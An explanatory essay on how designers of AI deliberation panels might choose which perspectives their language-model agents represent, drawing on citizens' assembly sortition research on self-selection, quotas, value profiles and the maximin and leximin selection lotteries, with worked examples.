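# Choosing which perspectives an AI deliberation panel should represent

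## AI deliberation panels and how citizens' assemblies are selected

In an AI deliberation panel, language-model agents, each assigned the outlook of a different person or group, discuss a question and together produce a recommendation, a policy or a set of arguments. The panel is modeled on the citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected residents deliberate on a public question and make recommendations. In both cases, someone has to decide whom to include.

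Suppose a chatbot company wants a policy on whether its chatbot may answer teenagers' questions about medication. It plans to have six AI agents discuss the matter and draft a rule, which may well depend on the perspectives they represent. The company could give the agents the outlooks of a parent, a teenager, a pharmacist, a school nurse, a privacy campaigner and a lawyer. It could instead survey the public and divide the seats in proportion to the answers. Each seat would then represent about 17 percent of the population, so an opinion held by 5 percent would be entitled to only 0.3 of a seat. Or the company could choose the six outlooks that conflict most.

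The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on an assembly that met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, where 40 citizens produced 20 proposals on AI policy. The organisers of such an assembly must find people who are willing to come. The company with six agents only has to write six descriptions, which is easier, but this approach is harder to defend.

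### Agents, personas and value profiles

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which, and uses this to continue a text. A language-model agent is a language model given a task. On each turn, it receives instructions and the conversation so far, then writes its next contribution. All six agents in the company's panel may run on the same model, with only their instructions differing.

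An agent's persona is the part of its instructions that makes it speak as a particular person or type of person. Some personas contain little more than demographic facts (a 58-year-old woman, rural, college degree), while others are short biographies. *OmouAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) is a system in which a user argues over a policy claim with simulated personas. Each persona is limited to three to five value commitments, the kinds of evidence it accepts and how cautiously it reasons from that evidence. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues keep the personas this short because earlier research found that irrelevant attributes make persona prompting work worse.

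A value profile is a description of what a person or group values or believes, used to condition an agent. One of the company's profiles might describe someone who thinks teenagers should be able to get health information in private and who distrusts firms that keep records. The term comes from Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. A researcher can get a profile by asking the person, or can infer it. To infer one, a language model reads a sample of the person's past ratings, for instance of statements that might count as hate speech, and describes the values that seem to lie behind them. A second model then predicts the person's other ratings from that description alone. On the four largest of the paper's six datasets, the descriptions kept more than 70 percent of the predictive information in the original ratings. They also predicted ratings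 better than demographic facts on four of the five datasets that recorded any, though two of those were small enough to make the comparison noisy. The exception was a survey of American political opinion, where party affiliation was highly predictive.

Researchers have used AI deliberation panels for different purposes. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, agents represented individual people and drafted AI policy on their behalf. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for advising decision-makers. Its agents debate a policy scenario, and the user receives each position with the reasons behind it, including the points on which the agents never agreed. *OmouAI* lets the user add a devil's advocate that only attacks, to expose weak arguments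 early.

*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark based on proposed US federal regulations, serves a similar purpose, but its personas work separately rather than as a panel. A model writes the comments that seven kinds of stakeholder, including industry, labour, law firms and private individuals, would be likely to submit. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) describes using opposed personas to train a model. Two agents, for example one focused on cutting costs and the other on quality, negotiate an answer. The model being trained receives a score for the answer they agree on, or zero if they fail to agree. The library contains 50 personas in 25 opposed pairs, which did not need to reflect how common each persona is in the population.

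### How a citizens' assembly fills its seats

Choosing the members of a body by lottery is called sortition. Organisers of a citizens' assembly cannot draw its members straight from the whole population with an equal chance for every resident, because residents are free to decline, unlike in jury service. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition* that those who praise sortition tend to picture this kind of draw.

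Citizens' assemblies recruit members in two stages. Organisers first send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen residents. Those willing to serve register and supply details such as age, education and political leaning. The organisers then draw the panel from this pool of volunteers.

Few people invited to join a citizens' assembly volunteer. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits assemblies, wrote to 30,000 households, reaching an estimated 60,000 eligible people. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that 1,715 of them volunteered for the 110 seats. That is 2.9 percent, within the usual range of 2 to 5 percent. The response was higher for a Swiss assembly on healthcare costs. The University of Zurich's *A reflection of the Swiss population that is as diverse as possible*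 reports 2,004 registrations from about 22,000 invitations, roughly one in eleven, for 100 seats.

People who volunteer differ from those who do not, and the resulting skew in the pool is called self-selection bias. In the British case, Flanigan, Gupta and their co-authors estimated that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white recipients joined at higher rates. In Switzerland, men, frequent voters and people with more schooling were over-represented among those who registered. The topic also skews the pool, since people who care little about a question seldom give up several weekends to discuss it. Only four of the 1,715 British volunteers described themselves as "not at all concerned" about climate change, although that group's share of the population was equivalent to 6.5 of the 110 seats. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) notes that the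 postal lists used to send invitations in countries without a population register, such as the UK and the US, under-represent rural areas and non-English-speaking households, among others.

A plain random draw from the pool passes the skew on to the panel. Four of the 1,715 volunteers were unconcerned, so a lottery for 110 seats would leave all of them out about 75% of the time. No selection method could have seated six unconcerned people, because the pool had only four. The only remedy would have been to send far more letters at the start.

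When the pool has enough people of each kind, organisers correct the skew with quotas. A quota sets the minimum and maximum number of panel members with a given value of an attribute. An attribute is any recorded feature of a candidate, such as age, party or view on the issue. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a panel of 40 that must contain between 19 and 21 women.

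Quotas help a panel resemble the population, but they can give volunteers unequal chances of being selected. *Mini-Public Selection*, a policy brief by Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), gives the example of a population in which 18 percent of people are "not very concerned" about climate change, and a panel of 100 with a quota of 16 to 20 seats for them. If they make up only 5 percent of the pool, a plain lottery seats about five. Suppose the pool has 1,000 members. To meet the quota, the organisers must fill at least 16 seats from just 50 people, who then have an average chance of selection of at least 32 percent, while the other 950 have an average chance of less than 9 percent. Much of the mathematics of sortition is about keeping that inequality as small as the quotas allow, using rules such as maximin, which makes the smallest chance as large as possible, and its refinement, leximin.

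### Diversity, representativeness and legitimacy

These quotas aim for representativeness, which is how closely the proportions of different groups on the panel match those in the population. Diversity is how much the panel members differ from one another, regardless of how many people in the population resemble them. A procedure has legitimacy if it gives those affected good reason to accept its results. Whether they do accept them is a separate matter, called perceived legitimacy. Everyday talk often blurs these three concepts, but a small example can show how they differ.

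Suppose sixty households share a courtyard and want a committee of three to decide what to do with it. Forty want a quiet garden, nineteen want a playground, and one wants the steps replaced with a ramp for a son who uses a wheelchair. The most representative committee has two garden households and one playground household. The most diverse committee has one household from each group, which gives one household as many seats as forty. Neither committee has much legitimacy if the caretaker picked its members. The residents would have better reason to accept three households drawn at random at a meeting where everyone had agreed to the draw. But about 29 percent of the time, that draw would select three garden households, a committee that is neither representative nor diverse.

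Organisers of real assemblies face the same gaps. The Swiss organisers added political attitudes to their selection criteria because they observed that mirroring the population does not guarantee a wide variety of opinions. The organisers of a recent panel on energy demand near Manchester also selected on political attitudes, alongside age, gender, occupation, ethnicity, disability, rural or urban residence and concern about climate change. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026), which describes that panel, adds that assemblies have not often selected on political views and have been politically unbalanced as a result.

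An assembly can lose legitimacy even when its composition looks right. A policy brief by Flanigan and colleagues recounts that between 2017 and 2018 an employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal connections instead of following the procedure. Activists who opposed the assembly's recommendations then questioned whether it had been biased towards certain outcomes, and they could do so without showing that the seven had changed anything.

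Which of these qualities matters most depends on what the panel is for. If the chatbot company only wants to hear objections before it publishes its rule, a second agent with the same outlook adds little, so diversity should guide the choice. If the agents will vote or negotiate a compromise that binds every user, the number of agents on each side affects the outcome, and the company must be able to tell users why their side had one seat and the other side had three.

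### What changes when agents fill the seats

The company can include the outlook of someone who would have ignored an invitation, so the shortage that hampered the British climate assembly need not arise. A panel of profiles also has no dropout. The Manchester panel had to recruit seven replacements for members whose circumstances changed, and *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) shows, with data from 25 assemblies, that dropout affects some groups more than others and so breaks quotas that the organisers had initially met. Some self-selection remains, however, because profiles inferred from a survey describe the kind of people who answer surveys. A model may also refuse a topic whichever profile it is given. Anthis and colleagues lost 53 of 6,000 discussions because models would not discuss biological research.

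Human assemblies typically have tens to hundreds of members because they cost a good deal per participant and are hard to facilitate at scale. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025), by contrast, describes agents conditioned on a persona as cheap and fast to deploy. The size of an AI panel and the number of seats each outlook occupies therefore become largely design choices. Human sortition can take for granted that each candidate should have as equal a chance as possible, because each person appears in the pool only once. This principle is harder to apply to an AI panel, because the same profile can appear three times in slightly different words, and a lottery that treats every entry alike will then give that outlook three times the chance.

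The designer of an AI panel also builds the pool, whereas assembly organisers choose the attributes and quotas but not who responds to the invitation. In *KITA AI*, a language model proposes the relevant demographic dimensions and each persona's value system, or the user supplies both. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that "a missing voice cannot be recovered downstream". An insider ordinarily fills the seats on an AI panel by hand, a practice that was treated as a scandal in Ireland.

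Organisers normally convene a citizens' assembly on a question only once, with one set of members who meet over several weekends, so nobody can find out what another draw from the same pool would have recommended. AI panels can be rerun many times. Anthis and his co-authors, for example, ran 1,000 discussions of a single policy topic with a stock of 368 personas. Reruns let a designer check whether a recommendation stays the same when the panel changes. They also let a designer keep drawing panels until one produces the recommendation the designer wanted, unless a rule fixed beforehand determines which run counts.

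The last difference, and the most serious for AI panels, is that an agent may not say what the person behind its profile would say, whereas a citizen speaks for herself. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues caution that the underlying model's biases persist even when it is given personas, and that nobody should treat its output as a consultation with the population. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) found its agents so alike that it used value profiles built from real assembly members' survey answers to test whether the prompts alone had caused the similarity. In a Korean policy setting, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that three properties are distinct: the visible features of deliberation, agreement with the population's views, and changes of mind in response to other agents. A lively transcript is therefore not evidence that the agents represent the public or influence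 each other. A designer could fill six seats in exact proportion to the public and still get the same view from all six agents.

Existing systems give the chatbot company little guidance on its six seats. In the Google DeepMind study, each agent represented one person or persona, and the researchers leave open how many agents should take part in real use and whom they should represent. They doubt that millions of agents could usefully join a single discussion, because of the computation required and the difficulty of accounting for every contribution. They mention possibly sampling people by their relevance to the decision, but someone would then have to say which features make a person relevant.

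## Deciding which attributes the panel must match

Every quota method starts from a list of attributes somebody has drawn up. A lottery can be perfectly fair within that list and still produce a panel that lacks an outlook central to the question, because nobody recorded who holds that outlook. An assembly is so small that it can resemble the population in only a few respects, as The Conversation's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* points out, and choosing those respects is partly a moral and political decision.

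When the Citizens' Assembly on Brexit recruited its members, Remain voters were slightly more likely than Leave voters to accept an invitation, so a panel that matched the census could still have leaned towards Remain. A case study on the assembly for the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, concludes that organisers need quotas for attitudes to the topic as well as demographic ones. Practitioners' guides are less firm and leave the decision to the organiser. Involve's *3. Representative*, a standard from a British charity for public participation, asks for attitudinal criteria "where relevant", and DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* says they are sometimes used, depending on the context.

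### More combinations than seats

A small panel cannot represent every combination of attributes, because the combinations quickly outnumber the seats. Suppose the chatbot company, which has six seats, records three yes-or-no facts about each profile: whether the person is a parent, takes medication regularly, and trusts firms with health records. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, two more than the seats. Each further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number, so ten attributes in total give 1,024.

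Real attributes have more than two values. A recent British survey recorded gender in three categories, age in four, type of area in three, ethnicity in five, disability in three, education in six and region in twelve, which gives 38,880 possible demographic combinations. Adding party (eight categories) and concern about climate change (four) brings the total to 1,244,160. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports that the median assembly in the OECD's database has only 40 members.

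Quotas avoid this explosion in combinations by handling each attribute separately. The seven demographic attributes then need limits for 36 categories, not 38,880. However, no quota guarantees representation for intersectional groups, which are defined by several attributes at once. A panel of 40 can meet quotas of 20 women and 20 rural residents even if every woman on it lives in a city.

Attributes the organisers don't match are left to chance, and a panel of 40 can differ widely from the population on them. Spada and Peixoto give the example of a policy that 60 percent of the population supports. In a random panel of 40, support will usually fall between 45 and 75 percent.

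### Which differences people care about

One way to shorten the list is to ask people what a representative would need to have in common with them. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, using the British survey just mentioned and a second one. They showed respondents pairs of invented candidates for an assembly and asked which would represent them better. In the first survey, 1,151 people judged five pairs for a general-purpose assembly and five for an assembly on climate change. Each profile listed the seven demographic attributes, plus party for the general-purpose assembly or climate concern for the climate assembly. In the second survey, 576 people judged ten pairs for a climate assembly and saw both party and climate concern.

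A computer generated the candidates at random, giving each an even chance of matching the respondent on each attribute, so people from rare groups saw as many matches as people from common ones. To measure the effect of a mismatch on an attribute, Kalayci and colleagues took the share of candidates each respondent chose among those who differed from her on it and subtracted the share she chose among those who matched. If she picked 40 percent of the candidates from other age groups and 60 percent of those from her own, an age mismatch lowered the share chosen by 20 percentage points. The average over all respondents is the attribute's average marginal component effect, the standard measure in experiments of this kind. Matches on one attribute were independent of matches on the others, so differences in age cannot explain the effect of party.

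The table gives each attribute's percentage of the summed effects in a task.

| Attribute | General assembly | Climate assembly, concern shown | Climate assembly, party and concern shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 36.3 | not shown | 27.8 |
| Climate concern | not shown | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| Region | 14.1 | 15.0 | 11.8 |
| Age | 14.1 | 13.0 | 11.1 |
| Education | 11.1 | 9.0 | 10.6 |
| Gender | 9.2 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
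| Ethnicity | 8.1 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| Type of area | 4.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Disability | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Party and climate concern each outweigh any single demographic attribute wherever they appear. They do not outweigh the seven demographic attributes combined, which account for more than 60 percent of the total in the first two tasks and about half in the third. The result therefore supports adding political and topical attributes to the list but gives little reason to remove the demographic ones.

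The evidence has some weaknesses. Each screen asked respondents who would better represent them, as someone with a similar background, experiences and concerns. The word "background" may have favoured demographics, and "concerns" may have favoured climate concern. The respondents came from an online panel, and 61 percent of those in the first survey had a degree, whereas Climate Assembly UK put the share of the population with any higher-level qualification at 27 percent. Respondents also chose between individuals, and someone who wants a representative like herself may still want a panel that includes people unlike her.

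A few respondents rejected the whole exercise. One wrote that a representative's background did not matter, only "whether they agree with my views", and that matching by background ends in stereotyping. Another objected to matching by fixed opinions as well as demographics, because "how and why they think and decide is relevant". When the second survey asked what other attributes would help, 261 people answered. The most common suggestions were qualities such as listening, openness and honesty (27 people), followed by income or class (22). Because these numbers are small and the people chose to comment, we cannot infer from them how widespread the objections are.

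Still, the stereotyping objection is a good reason not to treat a demographic match as proof that somebody shares your views. It is a weaker argument against demographic quotas, which can serve another purpose. One respondent said that ethnicity, gender and disability did not affect who represented them personally, but did matter for making sure that those groups were present. The point about reasoning is harder to answer, because census categories don't cover whether a person listens to others.

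### Whether demographic quotas carry opinions along

Organisers might hope to avoid awkward questions about opinion by setting quotas on age, education and region, which should balance opinions too if opinions follow those attributes. *No Stratification Without Representation* (Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia, 2019) works out when this is true. Its example has 500 women and 500 men, a panel of 20, and an opinion that half the population holds. A plain lottery gives the opinion ten seats on average, with a variance of roughly 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2 seats.

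If the panel must have ten women and ten men, and 90 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men hold the opinion, the variance falls to 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the typical deviation to 1.3 seats. If the opinion is equally common among women and men, the quota does not reduce the variance. Benadè and colleagues proved that such quotas can never increase the variance more than negligibly, so long as every person keeps the same chance of selection. In their tests on a large dataset of political attitudes, arbitrary divisions of the population seldom helped much, but divisions that a person had designed with the theory in mind did better.

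Everything therefore depends on how strongly the opinion follows the recorded attributes. Kalayci and colleagues tested this with climate concern, using their first survey's 1,151 respondents as the pool. To score a panel they used total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For each category, take the difference between its share of the panel and its share of the pool, ignoring the sign. Add the differences up and halve the sum:

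TV = ½ × (|panel share − pool share| for category 1 + the same for category 2 + …)

The result runs from 0, for a perfect match, to 1, and equals the fraction of seats that would have to move to a different category to make the shares match. In the pool, 3.7 percent were not at all concerned, 14.9 percent not very, 43.5 percent fairly and 37.8 percent very concerned. A panel of 40 with 1, 4, 17 and 18 members in those categories has shares of 2.5, 10, 42.5 and 45 percent. The four differences add up to 14.4 points, and half of that gives a distance of 0.072, or nearly three seats.

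Kalayci and colleagues drew 250 panels of 40 in each of four ways. Where quotas applied, they used the leximin procedure and allowed each quota one seat of slack in either direction. Purely random panels had a mean error of 0.0939 in climate concern, equivalent to 3.8 misplaced seats. With quotas on all seven demographic attributes, the mean error was 0.0945, no better than random selection, and one in twenty panels was off by more than 0.185, or over seven seats. Adding a party quota reduced the mean error to 0.0910, or 3.6 seats. A direct quota on climate concern cut it to 0.0353, or 1.4 seats. Even a panel that hit every target exactly would be off by 0.013, because 40 seats cannot reproduce the pool's percentages.

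Party helped little because Labour supporters, the largest group, split 45 to 55 on whether they were very concerned about the climate. The gap between some other parties was wide, with 69 percent of Green supporters in the pool very concerned and only 15 percent of Reform UK supporters. Applying the variance formula to all eight party groups shows that a party quota lowers the variance in the number of very concerned members by only 11 percent, and the typical deviation by about 6 percent. One attribute can stand in for another only if the two are much more strongly associated than this.

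The finding held for panels of 20, 60 and 80, and for tighter and looser quotas. The direct quota beat random draws every time, while demographic quotas sometimes helped a little and sometimes hurt a little. However, the finding concerns one attitude in one pool. If an opinion tracks age or region closely, quotas on those attributes might well match the panel on that opinion too, but an organiser who has not measured the opinion cannot know whether they do. The choice of lottery also affects groups outside the quotas, which de Azevedo and Gölz examine.

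A direct quota can be filled only if enough people in each category volunteer. Climate Assembly UK set one but had only four "not at all concerned" volunteers. It seated three of them and compensated with extra "not very concerned" members, who held 14.5 percent of the seats against 9.3 percent of the population. For another British climate jury, *Details of jury recruitment* reports that none of the people who responded were "not at all concerned".

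### How close one profile is to another

Panel designers must also decide how to combine the attributes they choose. Methods that spread seats across the range of outlooks use distances between people, so they need to determine, for example, whether a candidate from your party but a different generation is closer to you than one your age who votes the other way. Kalayci and colleagues tried to answer this question by predicting their respondents' choices.

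Their simpler model is a weighted distance. It measures the gap between respondent and candidate on each attribute from 0 to 1, multiplies each gap by a weight and adds the results. Someone aged 16 to 29 is a third of the scale away from someone aged 30 to 44, and the full scale away from someone over 60. Any mismatch in party counts as 1. The model needs eight weights, or nine when candidates have both party and climate concern. A fitting procedure sets them so that the chosen candidate tends to be nearer to the respondent than the rejected one. The other model was a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard tool for predicting choices between pairs. In this version, the importance of an attribute can depend on the respondent's own value of it, so the model needs between 224 and 280 coefficients.

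On respondents not used to fit either model, the distance model predicted 72.5 percent of choices correctly in the general task, 75.8 percent in the climate task and 68.7 percent when candidates had both party and concern. The larger model, with two hundred more coefficients, was about two points more accurate, at 73.8, 77.7 and 71.0 percent. Counting matches, with every attribute weighted equally, gave between 63 and 67 percent, and random guessing would give 50 percent.

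So a single distance measure is a usable approximation for everyone, as long as it weights attributes unequally. It still mispredicts roughly three choices in ten, partly because preferences are not always symmetric. People who were very concerned about the climate strongly preferred others like themselves to anyone less concerned, but the fairly concerned had no comparable preference for each other over the very concerned. No ordinary distance can reproduce this asymmetry, because the distance from A to B is the same as from B to A.

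The scale used to measure distance also matters. When both attributes were shown, climate concern had more weight than party in the distance model, the reverse of the order in the table above. The reversal disappeared when Kalayci and colleagues recoded concern, age and education as plain matches and mismatches. A designer who builds a distance between value profiles will face the same problem, because changing the units can change which profiles count as neighbours.

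### Demographic personas and recorded values

The omission test is a reason against the easiest way of making AI personas, which is to specify only their demographics. If demographic quotas leave the opinions of real people to chance, six personas of varied age, sex and region may not have varied values either. Real people at least hold their own opinions, whereas the language model supplies the values of a persona defined only by demographic facts, and the designer may not notice that the model has made that choice.

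Models often produce caricatures of the people they are asked to represent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic details of real survey respondents and compared the answers. Political leaning explains about 10 percent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but it explained 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the real figure was 1.5 percent and the models' figure reached 67 percent. An agent with a conservative persona and one with a liberal persona will therefore tend to disagree more than the people they stand for, and about more things. This exaggeration was hard to see in the overall totals, because the models reproduced the spread of American opinion quite well when asked for percentages instead of single answers.

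Other studies have found too little variety rather than too much. On half the questions tested in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), models agreed with the survey statement whatever demographic profile they were given. *More Is Not More* (2026) cites earlier research in which demographic personas understated how much opinions vary, and adding detail to the personas stopped helping beyond a point. These failures may depend on the method. The way of conditioning models on demographics in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) recovers more of the real spread than several alternatives. The four models Chen and colleagues used are also older than today's best, although the larger ones stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest.

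A designer with survey data can record the values directly and set quotas on them. Survey data can also supply outlooks that were scarce in the climate assembly. In Kalayci's first survey, for example, 43 of the 1,151 respondents were not at all concerned about the climate. Demographic facts are worth keeping too, because Sorensen and colleagues generally got their best predictions by combining them with values.

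Survey answers have a limit that Benadè and colleagues saw in human assemblies. An assembly is meant to produce informed opinion, which does not exist yet when quotas are set, so a quota on attitudes can only fix the views the panel starts with. Involve reports that the share of Climate Assembly UK members who were very concerned about climate change rose from 46 to 56 percent during the process.

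### What each value framework leaves out

A quota sheet could define "values" in several ways. The best-known option is Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which sorts people's motives into ten broad kinds, such as security, benevolence and achievement. Some of them conflict, as caring for others does with pursuing status. The questionnaire in *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) measures them by having respondents rate how well a series of short descriptions fits them, on a six-point scale. A designer may not need to collect new data, because *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) converts answers to 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, into scores on the ten values.

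Ten values are still too many to combine, since splitting each into high and low gives 1,024 types for six seats. The values are also only distantly related to the chatbot company's question, so matching on Schwartz scores would treat some people who disagree about it as interchangeable. For example, a parent and a school nurse may have the same high score for security, but the parent may want the chatbot to refuse so that a teenager goes to a doctor, while the nurse may want it to answer so that nobody guesses at a dose.

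Moral foundations theory describes the concerns behind moral judgments. In the version that *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) uses, these are care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and purity. The theory might separate the parent from the nurse if they differ over authority. But it covers only moral concerns, so it leaves out ambition, pleasure and curiosity. It also overlaps with Schwartz's list, so quotas on both would partly count the same thing twice. *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, for example, labels the same 140 moral statements under both schemes, giving each a single Schwartz value and as many foundations as apply. For broader coverage than the two theories gave, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, added duties, such as fidelity, and rights, such as freedom of expression, which is the category where a teenager's claim to privacy fits most naturally.

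A list of values drawn from what people say is longer. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected the reasons that users of a Reddit forum gave when judging one another's everyday dilemmas. They grouped the values in those reasons and in models' answers into 60 kinds. The ten most common kinds made up only 35 percent of the values people mentioned, while the models' own top ten made up 82 percent of theirs. Giving the models age and gender personas did not bring their judgments closer to people's, but giving them value profiles sampled from the human reasons improved the match by 64 percent. Reddit users are not a representative sample of the public, but the comparison favours including values explicitly in the profile.

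The remaining option is to ask about the issue itself, as Climate Assembly UK did. The company might ask whether a chatbot should answer a 15-year-old's question about doses, and whether parents should be told. Such questions require a new survey for every topic, and they don't show why people hold their views. Two people may both say the chatbot should refuse, one because they distrust technology firms and the other because they respect doctors. A rule that sends teenagers to a pharmacist's hotline would satisfy only the second person.

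For a panel that will vote or bargain, issue questions are the strongest candidates for quotas. Kalayci's respondents cared about attributes like climate concern, which demographic quotas failed to match. The surveys did not test broad values, so we don't know how much those matter to respondents, though only 13 of the 261 people who suggested further attributes mentioned personal values or religion. The company could set quotas on two or three issue questions, including one about reasons, and then use Schwartz scores to check that the panel's members don't all have similar values.

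However the panel's designers record values, they should prefer people's own answers to a model's reading of their writing. When Kim and colleagues had several models score how strongly texts expressed a value, the scores conflicted 48 percent of the time on whether a text was for or against that value. Asking the models to rank texts against each other reduced that to 29 percent, but rankings that inconsistent are still a weak basis for a quota.

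### When majorities choose the attributes

Choosing attributes by how much the average person cares about them lets the majority decide which differences count. In Kalayci's general task, disability had the smallest share of the total effect, at 2.3 percent, and would be dropped first. But only about a quarter of the respondents reported a disability, so the average mostly reflects how little the attribute matters to people without one. Averages also hide differences between groups on gender and age. The penalty for a candidate with a gender mismatch was 12.4 points among women and 4.6 among men. For an age mismatch, it was 20.8 points among respondents under 30 and between 10 and 12 in every older group. Kalayci and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory, but the larger penalties among women and young people recurred in all three tasks.

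The objection is right about averages. A designer can partly meet it by calculating the effects within each group and keeping any attribute that matters a great deal to even one group. This fails for the smallest groups, because a survey has too few respondents from them to measure the effects. Kalayci and colleagues themselves advise against selecting on similarity alone and would keep explicit safeguards for inclusion.

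How much a decision affects people is a better test for those safeguards than popularity. The public seems open to the idea, since Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies when those most affected* reports greater trust in assemblies that give those people a bigger say. Spada and Peixoto go further and argue that organisers should stop claiming to represent everyone with so few seats, and instead aim to include particular groups that existing institutions leave out. Even Climate Assembly UK, which aimed to mirror the population, kept five of its 110 places for groups that were very small or likely to drop out.

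The company could reserve a seat for a teenager who takes medication every day, regardless of how few there are or what the survey averages are. It could do the same for values that language models tend to neglect. Russo and colleagues found that people cite child welfare more often than models do, and a panel on this question almost certainly needs to represent it.

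## Quotas and the maximin lottery

Once organisers have chosen the attributes and set the quotas, an enormous number of panels may still qualify. The number of different groups of 100 in a pool of 1,000 volunteers has 140 digits, according to the policy brief by Flanigan and colleagues. Only a small fraction of those groups may meet the quotas, but that is usually still too many to list. Any random method of choosing a panel gives each volunteer some chance of a seat, even if nobody calculates it. The maximin lottery makes the smallest of these chances as large as the quotas allow.

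### The selection problem

Suppose the pool has n volunteers and the panel has k seats. For each value of each attribute, such as "rural" for type of area, the organisers set a lower quota ℓ and an upper quota u. A panel is feasible if it has exactly k members and, for every such value,

ℓ ≤ number of panel members with that value ≤ u

Organisers can add other conditions, for example that no two members share a household.

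A panel lottery gives each feasible panel P a probability λ(P). These probabilities add up to 1, and a panel that breaks a quota has no chance at all. A volunteer's selection probability is the total probability of the panels she is on:

π(i) = sum of λ(P) over all feasible panels P that include volunteer i

If the lottery includes three panels with her on them, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, her selection probability is 0.35.

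The selection probabilities of all n volunteers in the pool always add up to k, the panel size. This is because the sum counts each panel's probability once for each of its k members, and the panel probabilities add up to 1. A lottery can therefore raise one volunteer's chance only by lowering someone else's. If all the chances were equal, each would be k/n.

Quotas often make equal selection chances impossible. If a panel of k people is drawn from a pool of n and everyone has the same chance, k/n, a group with m members in the pool gets m × k/n seats on average. Chances can't be equal if that average is below the group's lower quota or above its upper quota. The average is often too low for groups that seldom volunteer and too high for groups that volunteer readily.

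### Eight volunteers for two seats

A small example shows how this works. Eight people volunteer for a panel of two, which must have one young member and one old, and one urban member and one rural. The volunteers are of four types:

| Type | Volunteers | Chance of each | Chance under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: young, urban | 3 | q/3 | 1/5 |
| b: young, rural | 2 | (1 − q)/2 | 1/5 |
| c: old, urban | 2 | (1 − q)/2 | 1/5 |
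| d: old, rural | 1 | q | 3/5 |

Only seven of the 28 possible pairs are feasible. An a can serve only with d, which gives three panels, and a b can serve only with a c, which gives four. Let q be the total chance that the lottery draws an a–d pair. Then d's chance of selection is q, and the chance of drawing a b–c pair is 1 − q. If chances are equal within each group, each a has a chance of q/3, and each b and each c has a chance of (1 − q)/2.

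Equal chances would mean 2/8, or 1/4, for everyone. For d to have 1/4, q must be 1/4, but then each a has only 1/12. For each a to have 1/4, q must be 3/4, which makes d's chance 3/4 too. The b's and c's need q to be 1/2, so no lottery can give everyone 1/4.

The maximin rule looks only at whoever has the smallest chance. That is never d alone, whose chance is three times that of each a, so the smallest chance is either q/3 or (1 − q)/2. Raising q increases the first and reduces the second, so the best value of q makes them equal:

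q/3 = (1 − q)/2, so 2q = 3 − 3q and q = 3/5

Everyone except d then has a chance of 1/5, and d has 3/5. These chances add up to 7 × 1/5 + 3/5 = 2, the number of seats. No lottery can achieve a higher minimum chance, because the five young volunteers share exactly one seat. Their average chance is 1/5, so at least one of them must have 1/5 or less.

The old rural volunteer, d, has a large chance of selection because of the combined effect of the two quotas. If the only quota were on age, each of the three old volunteers could have had a 1/3 chance. With both quotas, three other people can be selected only alongside d, so the lottery can raise their chances only by raising hers.

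### When the smallest chance is settled

Maximin can leave some volunteers' chances of selection undecided. Suppose the panel gains a third seat, reserved for one of two volunteers who live on an island and don't count towards the other quotas. The young volunteers still keep the smallest chance in the pool at 1/5. Maximin therefore accepts both a lottery that gives the islanders 1/2 each and one that gives them 1/5 and 4/5, even though their recorded attributes are identical.

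Leximin settles such cases by first making the smallest chance as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on through the pool. The islanders get 1/2 each, because any other split would leave one of them with less. For the same reason, leximin always gives equal chances to volunteers with identical attributes.

### Finding the best lottery without listing every panel

With eight volunteers we could write down all seven feasible panels. A real pool has far too many, but the best lottery never needs more than n + 1 of them, by a result in geometry called Carathéodory's theorem. The difficulty is finding the right ones. The 2021 *Nature* paper by Flanigan and colleagues does so with column generation, a technique that builds up the list one panel at a time. For maximin, it works as follows:

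1. Start with a few feasible panels and find the lottery over them that makes the smallest chance as large as possible.
2. Give each volunteer a price. The prices cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Choose them so that the most expensive panel on the list, counting the total price of its members, is as cheap as possible.
3. Search all feasible panels for the one with the highest total price.
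4. If it costs more than every panel on the list, add it and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

Volunteers get high weights when they keep the minimum selection probability low, typically because they are on too few of the listed panels. A new panel has a high total weight if it includes several of these volunteers.

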